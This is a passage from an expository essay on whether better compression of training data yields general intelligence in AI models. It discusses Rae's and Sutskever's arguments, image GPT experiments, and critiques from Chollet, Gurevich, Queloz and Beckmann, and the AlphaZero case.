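The argument fits best when a sequence is a series of examples of one task. Some web pages, such as conversion tables, vocabulary lists and solved exercises, look like that, but most do not. How much in-context learning a model gets from ordinary text therefore depends on the text as well as the training objective.

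In-context learning also complicates Rae's claim that better compression brings more general capabilities. A model can predict a passage from what it has stored in its weights or from the earlier text, and the code length is the same either way. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, show that which of these a model relies on affects what it can do. They trained networks with 20 million to 750 million weights on 10 billion tokens of books, and varied only the context window, the amount of preceding text the network could use. Scores on language-understanding and general-knowledge questions peaked at a window of about 2,048 tokens, while the loss on separate test texts was lowest at about 8,192. Lengthening the window from the first size to the second therefore improved text prediction but lowered the question scores.

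Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest this happens because a network with more useful text in view can reach the same loss while storing less in its weights, which leaves it less to draw on when the prompt is short. They also note that the test questions are short, which may partly explain why scores on them peaked earlier. Their networks were small, so the result may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

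### From a short description to general ability

The formula for the length of the prequential code is a theorem. If the training text arrives in random order, each new batch is also a fair test on unseen text from the same source. A small area under the loss curve then means that the model predicted unseen text well on average over the course of training. The 100 gigabytes of weights don't weaken this conclusion, because it rests on predictions the model made and doesn't require counting the possible models.

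The step from compression to knowledge has not been proved. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* asserts in a remark that the compression ratio characterises how well a model captures the knowledge in its data. It cites as support a finding that larger models tend to perform better than smaller ones even when their final losses are equal. This fits Rae's argument, since the larger models will usually have learned faster and so have a smaller area under the loss curve. But the finding fits equally well with the idea that extra weights lead training to a different and more useful solution, in which case the smaller area is only a by-product.

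A smaller area under the curve doesn't guarantee a better model after training. Suppose a developer adds a one-megabyte table of word frequencies to the training program, which makes the description 8 million bits longer. If the table saves 3 bits on each of the first 5 million tokens, the description still ends up 7 million bits shorter overall. But a model without the table would soon learn those frequencies anyway, and after 100 million tokens the two versions could have the same abilities. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* warns in a footnote that optimising directly for learning speed is risky because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

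*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives some evidence, from small experiments, that networks learn simple, regular mappings faster than irregular ones. For example, a language for ten colours and ten shapes has only 20 words to learn if each colour and each shape has its own word, and seeing a red square also helps with red circles. If each of the 100 combinations has an unrelated name, no example helps with any other. In the regular language, the adjustments from different examples reinforce one another, so the loss falls faster. The network could also name a combination it had never seen, which is a modest form of the general ability Rae has in mind.

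Rae's full claim also requires an assumption about the world. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* states it explicitly: a single, consistent mechanism generates all the data we observe, so a model that compresses the data better has come closer to that mechanism. The colours and shapes satisfy this assumption by construction. For web text it is only a hope, but a reasonable one, because the same physical world, languages and human motives shaped much of that text. Even the shortest possible description of the training text would not help with a task that has nothing in common with it.

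## Sutskever's argument: compressing data sets together

A short description of one data set helps with another only if the two have something in common. Sutskever based his argument on what data sets share in his August 2023 talk at the Simons Institute, "An Observation on Generalization". He wanted to give unsupervised learning the kind of mathematical guarantee that supervised learning has. The Decoder reports that he went back to ideas from 2016 because he could not discuss OpenAI's current work.

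### The guarantee for supervised learning

A developer who wants a program that labels photographs might choose it from a finite collection F of candidates, after trying them on n labelled examples. The training error is the share of those examples that a candidate gets wrong, and the test error is the share it would get wrong among new photographs from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

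test error − training error ≤ √( ln(2|F|/δ) / (2n) )

where |F| is the number of candidates. The proof takes three lines. For a single candidate, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the probability that the two errors differ by more than t to 2·exp(−2nt²). The probability that this happens to at least one candidate is at most |F| times as large. Setting 2|F|·exp(−2nt²) equal to δ and solving for t gives the bound. The example of the rule for plurals relied on the same kind of counting.

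If 1,000 bits are enough to specify any candidate, there are at most 2^1000 candidates. With 100,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the test error is then at most 6 percentage points above the training error. With 10,000 examples, the margin grows to 19 points. Sutskever requires the model to have fewer degrees of freedom than there are training examples. Large networks often violate this condition and still do well on new data, so supervised learning is less settled than his contrast suggests.

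For pretraining, a bound of this kind could cover the next-token loss on new text, but not an ability such as translation. Sutskever also pointed out that some data, such as a file of uniformly random bits, has no structure to learn. Any guarantee therefore needs an assumption that connects the data to the task.

Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* that density modelling, which means learning how probable each possible input is, had brought disappointing gains because such methods have "no knowledge of the supervised tasks". Next-token pretraining, the method later used to train GPT, is density modelling of text. By 2023 Sutskever was arguing that it can help with those tasks if the model is good enough.

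### Learning a mapping without matched pairs

The 2015 paper proposed a different method, which Sutskever calls distribution matching. The learner has two collections of data, X and Y, with no known correspondence between their items. It looks for a function F that makes F(X) statistically indistinguishable from Y.

A substitution cipher is the simplest case. Someone has replaced each letter of an English book with another, using the same replacements throughout. A codebreaker has this book and a shelf of ordinary English books, but no sentence in both forms. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so writing down the right one takes only log2(26!), or about 88 bits. Very few of the wrong keys would turn the book into anything resembling English. Encoding a letter takes 4.7 bits if all 26 are equally likely, but at most about 1.3 bits in English, by Shannon's estimate. Each extra letter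 of cipher text therefore cuts the number of plausible keys by a factor of about ten, and after a few dozen letters only one should remain.

Sutskever likes this example because it is clear why the method has to work. The right F always satisfies the condition, and with rich enough data hardly any other simple function does. The restriction to simple functions is necessary because an unrestricted function can turn any collection of texts into any other. The outputs must also be varied. If they are only "yes" and "no", each half the time, a function that swaps the two answers matches just as well as the right one.

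Sutskever and colleagues acknowledged both limits and found a similar ambiguity in an experiment. They shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in the same way for every image and trained networks to undo the shuffle without matched pairs. One network found where each pixel belonged but reversed black and white.

Their other results were mixed. The method solved ciphers on single letters and on the 1,000 most frequent words without a mistake. When they gave it English and Spanish books, it failed to pair words with similar meanings. In a third experiment, they replaced the letters of *The Origin of Species* with digits, and then the digits with images of handwritten digits. They trained a classifier so that runs of 20 outputs would have the same statistics as runs of the digit text. This alone did not produce an accurate classifier. Adding four labelled images reduced the error to 4.7 per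 cent, but with two it was 72 per cent.

*Unsupervised Speech Recognition via Segmental Empirical Output Distribution Matching* (2018) applied the idea to recognising phonemes, the separate sounds of speech. The error rate was 40.1 per cent when the language model that supplied the output statistics did not match the speech, compared with 31.1 per cent for supervised training. So distribution matching needs two sources with very similar structure and a simple mapping between them. Sutskever conceded that real machine-learning problems rarely meet these conditions.

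### What two files have in common

His next step drops both requirements. Take any two files, X and Y, and a good compressor C, and write C(X) for the length of the compressed version of X. Then

C(X,Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y)

up to a small term, because the compressor can always process the files one after the other and mark where the second begins. It can do better if patterns in X also shorten the code for Y. Sutskever calls the number of bits saved in this way the shared structure:

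shared structure = C(X) + C(Y) − C(X,Y)

For example, if X compresses to 10 megabits alone, Y to 4, and the two together to 11, they share 3 megabits of structure. A receiver who already has X needs only 1 more megabit to reconstruct Y, instead of 4. When sizes are measured by the shortest programs that output the data, rather than by a compressor, this saving is called algorithmic mutual information.

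The cipher is a special case. If X is the shelf of English books and Y is the enciphered book, a good compressor can learn English from X, use 88 bits to encode the key, and then encode Y as ordinary English. It doesn't need explicit instructions to look for a key, because finding one saves bits. Sutskever proposes letting X be a large collection of unlabelled data and Y the data for a target task. Lowering the combined code length then rewards the compressor for finding anything in X that helps with Y.

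The size of the saving depends on the compressor. Gzip only finds repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes, so two identical one-megabyte files compressed together take up about twice as much space as one. A stronger compressor would store the second file as a short reference to the first. This is why Sutskever expects better compressors to extract more shared structure.

Compressing X and Y together could also save bits without helping with the task. Suppose X is a library of novels and Y is a chemistry exam with answers. Both are in English, so the novels help predict the wording of the questions, and the two files could share a lot of information even if the novels don't help with a single answer. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a reconstruction of the talk, avoids this problem by defining Y more narrowly. The receiver already has the questions, and only the answers given those questions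 count towards the code length, so any bits that X saves must come from predicting the answers better.

### Regret

Sutskever uses the concept of regret to turn this idea into a guarantee. Suppose a learning algorithm compresses Y with unlimited access to X. Its regret is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the best possible method. If the regret is low, the algorithm has got almost all the help that X can give, whether X contains the answers or only random noise.

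The best possible method, in Sutskever's account, is to find the shortest program. For any computable compressor C,

K(X) ≤ C(X) + K(C) + constant

where K(C) is the length of the shortest program for the compressor itself. The proof is a simulation argument. If C reduces X to 10 megabits and its decompressor is a program of 1 megabit, then a program that contains both can output X, so the shortest program is at most about 11 megabits. The constant covers the instructions for running one part on the other. No compressor can beat the shortest program by more than its own length plus this constant.

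The same argument works when the program may read X. Let K(Y|X) be the length of the shortest program that outputs Y when it has access to X. Then

K(Y|X) ≤ C(Y|X) + K(C) + constant

and K(Y|X) is, by definition, the ideal use of unlabelled data. X is here an entire data set, not a few examples in a prompt, so the program may use anything that a learner could extract from all of it.

These inequalities limit regret, but they don't imply that X and Y share anything. If they share nothing, K(Y|X) is about as large as K(Y), and even the ideal method gets no help from X. Low regret guarantees only that nobody could have used X much better. This is weaker than the guarantee in supervised learning, where a low training error can ensure that a classifier will do well. Sutskever acknowledged that the unlabelled data might turn out to be useless. His argument therefore assumes that X and Y share structure.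 For web text and common tasks this assumption is mild, because people have posted many translations, worked sums and answers to questions. It is much stronger for a task that resembles nothing anyone has written about.

Developers also cannot confirm that regret is low, because K(Y|X) cannot be computed. By contrast, they can find out every term in the supervised bound, which depends on the training error, the number of candidates and the number of examples. Comparing a method with a better rival can show that it has some regret. If the rival compresses Y to 0.8 megabits and the first method needs 1 megabit, the first method's regret is at least 0.2 megabits minus the length of the rival's program. But failing to find a better rival does not show that regret is low. In practice, developers can measure regret only relative to other methods they have tried, and Sutskever offered the uncomputable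 version as a way of thinking about the problem.

The constants matter when Y is small. A hundred labels with ten possible values contain only 332 bits, so a constant of a few thousand bits would make the inequality uninformative. Compressing many data sets together reduces this problem because the constant then applies once to the whole collection.

### Why one can "just compress everything"

A network cannot take the whole web as a prompt and then consult it while predicting Y. Developers can, however, train a network on both X and Y. Sutskever justified this substitution with a classical theorem:

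K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), up to a logarithmic term

One direction is easy to prove. A program for X, followed by a program that turns X into Y, outputs both files, and the logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the first program ends. Sutskever left out the proof of the other direction, which he called "slightly more tricky", but it requires only a counting argument.

1. Let m be K(X,Y), which might be 11 megabits. There are fewer than 2^(m+1) programs of at most m bits, so they output fewer than 2^(m+1) pairs of files.
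2. Suppose about 2^k of these pairs have X as their first file. Someone who has X can run all the programs side by side and list these pairs as they appear. Giving Y's position in the list takes about k bits, so K(Y|X) is at most about k.
3. At most about 2^(m−k) files can each be the first file in 2^k pairs, because otherwise there would be too many pairs. Giving X's position in a list of such files takes about m − k bits, so K(X) is at most about m − k.
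4. Together, K(X) + K(Y|X) is at most about m, which is K(X,Y).

In the example, k is 1 megabit and m − k is 10 megabits. The listing procedure also needs m and k as inputs, but writing down a number of that size takes only about 23 bits.

The shortest description of both files is therefore about as good for Y as the ideal method that uses X. Joint compression also fits the way developers train networks, which is to put all the data together and lower the total loss. The code lengths of separate items add up, so including another data set adds more terms to the same loss. *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* argues that there is no need to start from K(Y|X), since anyone looking for the simplest explanation of all their observations would aim for K(X,Y) from the start.

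A prequential code gives a practical version of the same quantities. If Alice sends Bob X and then Y, the number of bits she uses for Y stands in for K(Y|X) under her training method. If she instead sends Y starting from a fresh network, the number of extra bits she needs shows how much X helped. Experiments can measure this difference, unlike the ideal shared structure.

Sutskever's argument is weaker for a single task when X is enormous. Suppose the best joint description has 10 trillion bits, and the task data would take a million bits without any help from X. A compressor within one ten-millionth of the best total may still use a million extra bits, and all of them could be on that task. It would then have learned nothing from X that helps with the task. The total does limit how often this can happen, since a million extra bits spread over a thousand such tasks would average about a thousand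 bits each. The argument therefore supports expecting broad competence more than it supports predicting any one ability.

### Gradient descent as program search

Nobody can search for the shortest program directly, so Sutskever connects the argument to how neural networks are trained. A neural network is a circuit, which is a small computer with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of steps. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss. Sutskever describes this as a search over the programs that the network can represent. A larger network can represent more programs, including those of many smaller networks, and should therefore have less regret.

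Sutskever used the simulation argument to explain why new network designs seldom help much. An existing design can usually imitate the new one easily. The transformer, the design behind GPT, was an exception. Older recurrent networks had to store everything they had read in a state of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at each earlier token. He suggested that a recurrent network with a vast state might have done as well.

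This link is an analogy that no theorem supports. Critics who emphasise limited computing power point out that the definition of K covers all programs, however long they run. Gradient descent, by contrast, starts from one network and improves it in small steps, so it may never reach a good program that the network could represent. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a published conversation, a participant named Kaarel argues that SGD probably could not invent most mathematical concepts at any feasible scale, even though they are useful for prediction. People invent them by thinking about what kind of concept they need. One can answer that a model trained on human writing doesn't have to invent calculus, because textbooks already explain it, but this doesn't apply to concepts nobody has thought of yet.

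In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tested on a small scale whether training finds simple programs. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later improves sharply on new ones. They estimated each network's complexity by how far they could compress it. Without regularisation, which is extra pressure towards simpler networks, complexity rose and stayed high, and the network never generalised. With regularisation, complexity rose during memorisation and then fell as the network began to generalise. Lowering the loss was therefore not enough to produce a simple program. Pretraining on mostly new text is more favourable, because memorising does little to lower the loss there.

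According to *Does compression research have any analogue of training behavior in ML research?*, a forum post about the talk, an audience member also pointed out that the order of the data matters in training but not for Kolmogorov complexity. Swapping X and Y changes K(X,Y) by only a few bits, because a short program can swap them back, whereas a network trained on X and then Y can differ greatly from one trained in the opposite order. According to *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization*, an online summary of the talk, Sutskever replied that order matters because SGD is a weak search procedure, so features that a network learns early tend to persist. He said that the analogy was "very clearly not universally applicable" but useful for explaining where unsupervised learning comes from. On this view, a bad order is one more source of regret, which developers can reduce by shuffling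 the data, although this doesn't make the search exhaustive.

### The evidence from images

Sutskever did not use GPT as his main evidence, because its success with text has a simpler explanation than shared structure. The web contains many documents with repeating patterns, such as lists of English words with their French translations, and a model can continue such a list by learning which text usually follows which. He wanted a case where the training data did not already contain the task. Photographs without labels or captions, for example, include no examples of naming the animal in a picture.

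Chen, Radford, Sutskever and colleagues described the experiment, image GPT, in *Generative Pretraining From Pixels* (2020), three years before the talk. They shrank each image to between 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels and reduced its colours to a palette of 512. They laid the pixels out in one row, as if they were tokens, and trained a transformer to predict each pixel from the earlier ones. The network had no built-in information about which pixels were next to each other in the picture.

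To find out what the network had learned, they froze its weights and recorded the activity of one of its layers for each labelled image. They then trained a linear probe, a classifier that can only take weighted sums of its inputs, on these recordings. If a classifier this simple does well, the network must already have largely separated the categories. The probe worked best on layers near the middle of the network. Activity towards the end was less useful for classification, perhaps because those layers were mainly computing the prediction of the next pixel.

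The main tests used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, small images in ten categories. On ImageNet, accuracy rose with both the size of the network and the resolution:

| Network | Weights | Image size | Probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT-S | 76 million | 32 × 32 | 41.9% |
| iGPT-M | 455 million | 32 × 32 | 54.5% |
| iGPT-L | 1.4 billion | 32 × 32 | 60.3% |
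| iGPT-L | 1.4 billion | 48 × 48 | 65.2% |
| iGPT-XL | 6.8 billion | 64 × 64 | 68.7% |

The largest network had also trained on 100 million images from the web. Combining five of its layers raised its score to 72.0 per cent. SimCLR, a method designed to learn useful image features, reached 76.5 per cent with 375 million weights and full-size images. On CIFAR-10, a probe on iGPT-L scored 96.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 for SimCLR and 94 for a network pretrained on ImageNet with labels. When Chen and colleagues trained all of iGPT-L's weights on the labelled images, it scored 99.0 per cent, matching the best result from supervised pretraining.

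The networks had thus learned a good deal about image categories from predicting pixels, without being shown labels. This is strong evidence that photographs and their labels share structure and that next-pixel training can find some of it. The evidence that better compression caused this learning is weaker. As each network trained, its loss fell and its probe accuracy rose, but longer training could have caused both. Larger networks also had higher probe accuracy at equal loss, so the loss did not determine how useful the features were. Rae's argument could explain this, since a larger network that learns faster has a smaller area under its loss curve. But the argument applies only to the first pass through the data, and most of these networks made about a hundred passes through ImageNet.

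The researchers also did not measure the code length of the labels. A probe on iGPT-L for ten categories has 1,536 × 10 weights, which take about 246,000 bits at 16 bits each. Listing the labels of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes only 166,000. The probe would be a shorter description only if its weights could be stored in fewer bits, or if Alice used a prequential code and never sent them. High accuracy therefore suggests that K(Y|X) is smaller than K(Y), but doesn't show by how much.

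Sutskever himself pointed out another gap in his theory, which does not explain why a linear probe should work. A short program could contain all the information about an image's category in a form that no weighted sum can recover. He thought the reason must be deep, and offered only a speculation based on a comparison in the same paper. Chen and colleagues had trained a second version of iGPT-L, in the style of the language model BERT, to fill in hidden pixels from those on all sides. Its probe accuracy was more than 1 point lower on CIFAR-10 and 6 points lower on ImageNet. Sutskever suggested that neighbouring pixels are usually enough to fill a gap, whereas predicting the first pixel of a new row may require a grasp of the whole image so far. When the researchers trained all the weights for classification, most of the difference disappeared, and the BERT version was slightly ahead on ImageNet.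 Both networks apparently contained the information, but it was harder for a linear probe to recover from the BERT version.

Pixel prediction did not become the usual way to train image models, but Yan, Liang and colleagues returned to it in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025). Using networks of up to about 450 million weights at the standard sizes, they found that it improves as predictably as language modelling. From smaller runs, they forecast an ImageNet probe accuracy of 46.39 per cent for a run with five times as much computing, and obtained 46.41 per cent. However, pixels needed 10 to 20 times as many tokens per weight as text, which the researchers attribute to a single pixel having little meaning compared with a word.

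Yan and colleagues also asked how to divide a computing budget between a larger network and more data. For 32 × 32 images, the split that gave the lowest loss was close to the best one for classification, which is consistent with Sutskever's argument. Completing a half-hidden picture required a split with more data. They project that pixel prediction would need about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to reach 80 per cent on ImageNet, an extrapolation far beyond their largest run. Methods designed for images achieve comparable results with 2,000 to 5,000 times fewer operations. Most of the bits in a photograph describe texture and small changes of colour, so nearly all of a network's computation can go to details that have no bearing on what the picture shows.

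## The argument that compression is not sufficient for intelligence or understanding

Rae and Sutskever expect a good enough compressor to find whatever structure its data contain. A common reply is that compression is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient. A good enough compressor that is not intelligent would show that compression is not sufficient, while an intelligent system that does not compress would show that it is not necessary.

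### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argues that skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as high as they like with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so people who play it well must have used a general ability to learn it, but a chess program may have reached the same level in a way that would not help it learn anything else.

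Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. Priors are the relevant information that the system had before training, and experience is the relevant new information it took in during training. Chollet expresses both relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.15 and the other needs 0.9, they score 0.5/0.25 = 2 and 0.5/1 = 0.5 per unit of skill. The faster learner counts as four times as intelligent on this task.

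A model's final loss is a measure of skill in this sense, because it doesn't show how much text the model needed to reach it. Rae's prequential code is closer to what Chollet wants, because both slow learning and built-in knowledge make it longer. But it has no counterpart to generalisation difficulty. Batches of shuffled web text all come from the same distribution, while Chollet wants to test systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers anticipated.

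In the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel questioned the distinction between skill and intelligence. He gave the example of a maths problem that states what fractions of a class of 30 are 11, 12 and 13 years old, and asks how many students are some other age. Chollet replied that a language model can solve this by finding a stored template and filling in the numbers. He would call it intelligent if it could put together a new program from pieces when no template fits. He argued that more templates make a model more useful but can never cover everything, because the world keeps changing. In a static world, he said, evolution could have hard-coded the right behaviour into people, as it has in many insects.

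Patel answered that larger models also get better at learning. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate the language, although it was not in the training data. We would expect this if pretraining rewards networks for learning quickly from their prompts. A network can store a general way of learning, so Chollet's distinction between memory and intelligence is less sharp than it looks. Chollet accepted that reasoning needs stored building blocks. The remaining dispute is over how unfamiliar a task can be before a model fails, which Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to test.

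### Fitting the past and preparing for the future

Chollet's formula contains a more direct argument against compression. Consider the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples, and the shortest one that performs well enough on the test. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the test program that someone would still have to write if they already had the training program:

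generalisation difficulty = K(test program | training program) / K(test program)

If the test program is 1,000 bits long, and producing it from the training program takes another 200 bits, the difficulty is 0.2. If the training program already does well on the test, the difficulty is zero. A system that always chooses the simplest program that fits its data can therefore succeed only on tasks of zero difficulty. Preparing for an uncertain future takes extra information, which Chollet calls "antagonistic to policy compression" (a policy is a rule for how to behave). In his example, a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that would have earned the most sweets so far would be badly prepared for adult life.

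He also gives a small numerical example. A program learns from two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). One of the shortest rules that fits them is "true if x is above 0", but this rule mislabels a third point, −0.1, which is true. A program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one takes up more space, but it labels the third point correctly, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true point and 0.65 from the false one.

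The example depends on the third label being true. If it had been false, the short rule would have been right and the longer program wrong, and two points aren't enough to show which is more likely. A good sequential compressor would give weight to both. If it gave "true" a probability of only 1/1,000 and the label was true, encoding it would take about 10 bits, compared with 1 bit at a probability of 1/2. The overconfidence that Chollet has in mind therefore already increases code length, for real networks as well as ideal ones.

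His argument is also about compressing behaviour, which can discard any detail that has not yet affected the right response. Pretraining compresses text, so a model has to predict details of medieval law and plumbing whether or not anyone has asked about them. A real network still keeps only what helped it predict its training text, and the objection applies to whatever it left out.

In *On a measure of intelligence*, the logician Gurevich (2024) criticises Chollet's formula for depending on the choice of programming language. The formula uses a ratio of two complexities to measure a task's difficulty. Changing the language can add a constant to each complexity, which is harmless for long data but not for a ratio of the lengths of two short programs. In Gurevich's example, complexities of 1 and 100 give a difficulty of 1/100. In a language where every complexity is a million bits larger,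 the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost 1. Researchers could agree on a plain language with little built in, but they still could not compute the two complexities, and no computable estimate stays within any fixed margin of the true values.

Sutskever's shared structure also has the second problem but is less exposed to the first. It is calculated by adding and subtracting complexities, so if it came to several megabits, switching between two ordinary programming languages would change it little. Gurevich also doubts that efficient learning accounts for everything people call intelligence, although he accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have found the one true definition, and his formula isn't needed for his informal point that skill gained through unlimited practice reveals little about the ability to learn something new.

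### Kepler and the stenographer

The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann ask about understanding rather than intelligence. Johannes Kepler condensed two decades of planetary observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but that would not have improved anyone's understanding of the planets, as Kepler's laws did.

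Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is the "representational shadow" of understanding rather than understanding itself. Understanding a domain means having a mental model of how its parts are related, which makes the domain more predictable and therefore easier to compress. But successful compression does not reliably show understanding, because very different kinds of regularities can shorten the same data. A program that makes .zip files exploits repeated strings and common symbols, which are real patterns, but only in the notation. Likewise, the stenographer's method would work on other texts in the same notation but could not predict where Venus will be next month. A language model might therefore have captured regularities in the world or only in the words. They add, though, that even regularities in the words can go much deeper than the frequencies of short phrases, as grammar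 does.

Compressionists can reply that the stenographer's shorthand soon stops shortening the records, so the best compressor has to find the laws of planetary motion, as Kepler did. Suppose the records contain 10,000 entries on known dates, each giving a planet's position as one angle, to the nearest sixtieth of a degree, written out in 40 characters. With 21,600 possible angles, a position takes 14.4 bits if nothing helps to predict it.

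| How the positions are recorded | Bits per entry | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 320 | 3,200,000 |
| Perfect shorthand | 14.4 | 144,000 |
| A smooth curve for each planet, which leaves 8 possible values | 3 | 30,000, plus the curves |
| Kepler's laws, which leave 5 possible values | 2.3 | 23,000, plus the laws and orbits |

In this example, the stenographer can't get below 144,000 bits without some astronomy, so the reply is right that the savings run out. But they are large, because shorthand alone removes more than 95 per cent of the bits. Noticing that planets move smoothly removes most of the rest. Kepler's laws save another 7,000 bits compared with the fitted curves, about 0.2 per cent of the original records, and may also take fewer bits to write down. An ideal compressor would make that saving, but a real one could come within a fraction of a per cent of the best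 result using curves that don't explain why planets move as they do. The reply that "the best compressor must be Kepler" is therefore about ideal compressors.

The reply is stronger when the data are more varied. Queloz and Beckmann point out that Kepler's laws compress planetary positions well but do not help with tides or falling objects. Newton's laws cover all three, so they are the shorter description of data that include all three. Web text is extremely varied, so general principles help a network compress it more than they would help a network compress Brahe's tables alone.

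### Opaque understanding and brittleness

People prefer theories that are short as well as accurate. They have to remember a theory and use it, show others that they can be trusted, and teach it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the need to convince and teach other people pushes human understanding towards a few clear principles. They express the trade-off as choosing the model M that minimises

L(D_future | M) + λ · L(M)

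This is the length of a two-part code, except that the data are still to come and λ sets how much simplicity matters. Suppose a theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and leaves 50,000 bits of data unexplained, while a network takes a million bits and leaves 40,000. With λ = 1, the theory has the shorter total, at 51,000 bits to the network's 1,040,000, but with λ = 0 the network does better because only the unexplained data count.

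A system trained for accuracy alone is close to the second case. Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate, and they put large climate models in the same category. Rae's argument leads to the same expectation because Alice never sends the weights under a prequential code, so a network gains nothing from having weights that a person could read.

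Queloz and Beckmann call this a form of understanding, so they accept that a network might have captured how the world works even if nobody can interpret it. But that is harder to check when the network can't be interpreted. People usually test understanding by asking for an explanation, and a language model could imitate the millions of explanations in its training data. Its performance on difficult or hypothetical cases is better evidence. So is the pattern of its mistakes, because someone with a slightly wrong theory makes consistent mistakes.

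Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer apply a test of this kind in *The Debate over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023). In a passage that Queloz and Beckmann quote, they call the "brittleness" of AI systems (their unpredictable errors and failure to generalise robustly) a key indicator that the systems lack understanding. This is evidence that the compression those systems achieved was not sufficient for understanding. It can't show that better compression would also be insufficient, because a model that fails on unusual wording could still lower its loss by learning to handle it. They were also writing about the models of early 2023, and newer ones may not make the same errors.

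### What a good predictor may still lack

A system that predicts extremely well may still lack other abilities, such as search. The rules of chess are short and determine how the board will look after any move, but someone who knows them may have no idea which move to make. With about 30 legal moves per turn, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences.

Kolmogorov complexity measures a program's length but not its running time, so it leaves out the difficulty of search. A program that plays chess perfectly needs to be only slightly longer than the rules, because it can consist of the rules and an instruction to examine every possible game, but it would never finish in practice. Search is no obstacle for an ideal compressor with unlimited time, but it can be most of the computation a real system has to do.

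Another gap is action. Suppose barometers tend to fall before storms. One model might first predict the barometer and then the storm from the barometer, and another might do the reverse. If both describe the same joint probabilities, they give the records the same code length, since

P(barometer) · P(storm | barometer) = P(storm) · P(barometer | storm)

Neither model can therefore determine from these records alone whether pushing the needle down would cause a storm, but anyone who can reach the needle can find out by pushing it. Text partly makes up for this because people have written about many experiments, but it can't contain the results of experiments nobody has done. Chollet made a related point about learning in October 2025, in a passage quoted on the programmer Willison's blog. He wrote that understanding is "always self-built" and comes from actively making and debugging one's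 own mental models. Gradient descent also builds and corrects a model, but during ordinary pretraining the network doesn't choose what to try next.

Compression also measures how many bits are saved, regardless of how much they matter. Leaving "not" out of a warning on a medicine could kill someone, yet predicting that word may save no more bits than predicting a comma. The usefulness of a short description also depends on its purpose. Queloz and Beckmann give an example from logic, where a single connective meaning "not both", written ↑, can replace "and", "or", "not" and the rest. The smaller vocabulary is valuable to someone studying logic itself, but it makes reasoning awkward because "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B).

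Marcus Hutter's work separates prediction from intelligence, although his prize rewards compression. Chollet quotes Hutter and Shane Legg's summary of some 70 definitions of intelligence, which describes it as the ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Hutter's theoretical ideal, an agent called AIXI, predicts its environment by giving more weight to shorter programs, then searches its possible actions for those with the highest expected reward. Compression supplies the predictions, but AIXI also needs the search, the actions and the reward.

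Proponents of the compression argument can answer that text records people searching, acting and deciding what matters, so a model that predicts the text well enough must be able to do the same. This is plausible for an ideal predictor, up to the level of the people who wrote the text. A real model may have learned how strong players play a game and still lack the computing steps to find the move a strong player would make. Even a perfect prediction of a human's move doesn't help find a good move when the human would have chosen a bad one.

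### AlphaZero and the claim that compression is necessary

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had already done this for Go in 2017, and it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Neither program trained on human games, so compressing human data is not necessary for superhuman skill.

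Both programs combine a neural network with search. The network takes a position, assigns a probability to each move and estimates who will win. A search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and usually produces better move probabilities than the network's own. The program plays both sides of a game this way. Afterwards, the network trains to predict the search's probabilities and the winner, and the next games use the improved network.

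Compressionists reply that self-play generates data and the network then models them. This is true of AlphaGo Zero, whose loss term for moves is an average code length, as in pretraining.

However, the reply also implies that the search, rather than compression, finds the better moves. Without the search, the network would be learning to predict its own move probabilities, which it already does perfectly. In DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo Zero, the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the network alone had 3,055. A lead of 200 points means winning about three-quarters of the time. DeepMind also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted human moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of training.

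Compression might still be necessary in the weaker sense that an intelligent system has to end up with a compact model of its domain. AlphaGo Zero meets this condition. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and its network, with tens of millions of weights, plays well in positions it has never seen. Queloz and Beckmann make a similar point about people whose understanding is hard to put into words. A chess grandmaster may be unable to explain a judgement, but relies on a general sense of what good positions are like. This kind of compression is lossy, so it doesn't support the claim that a system must learn by finding a short, exact description of a large data set.

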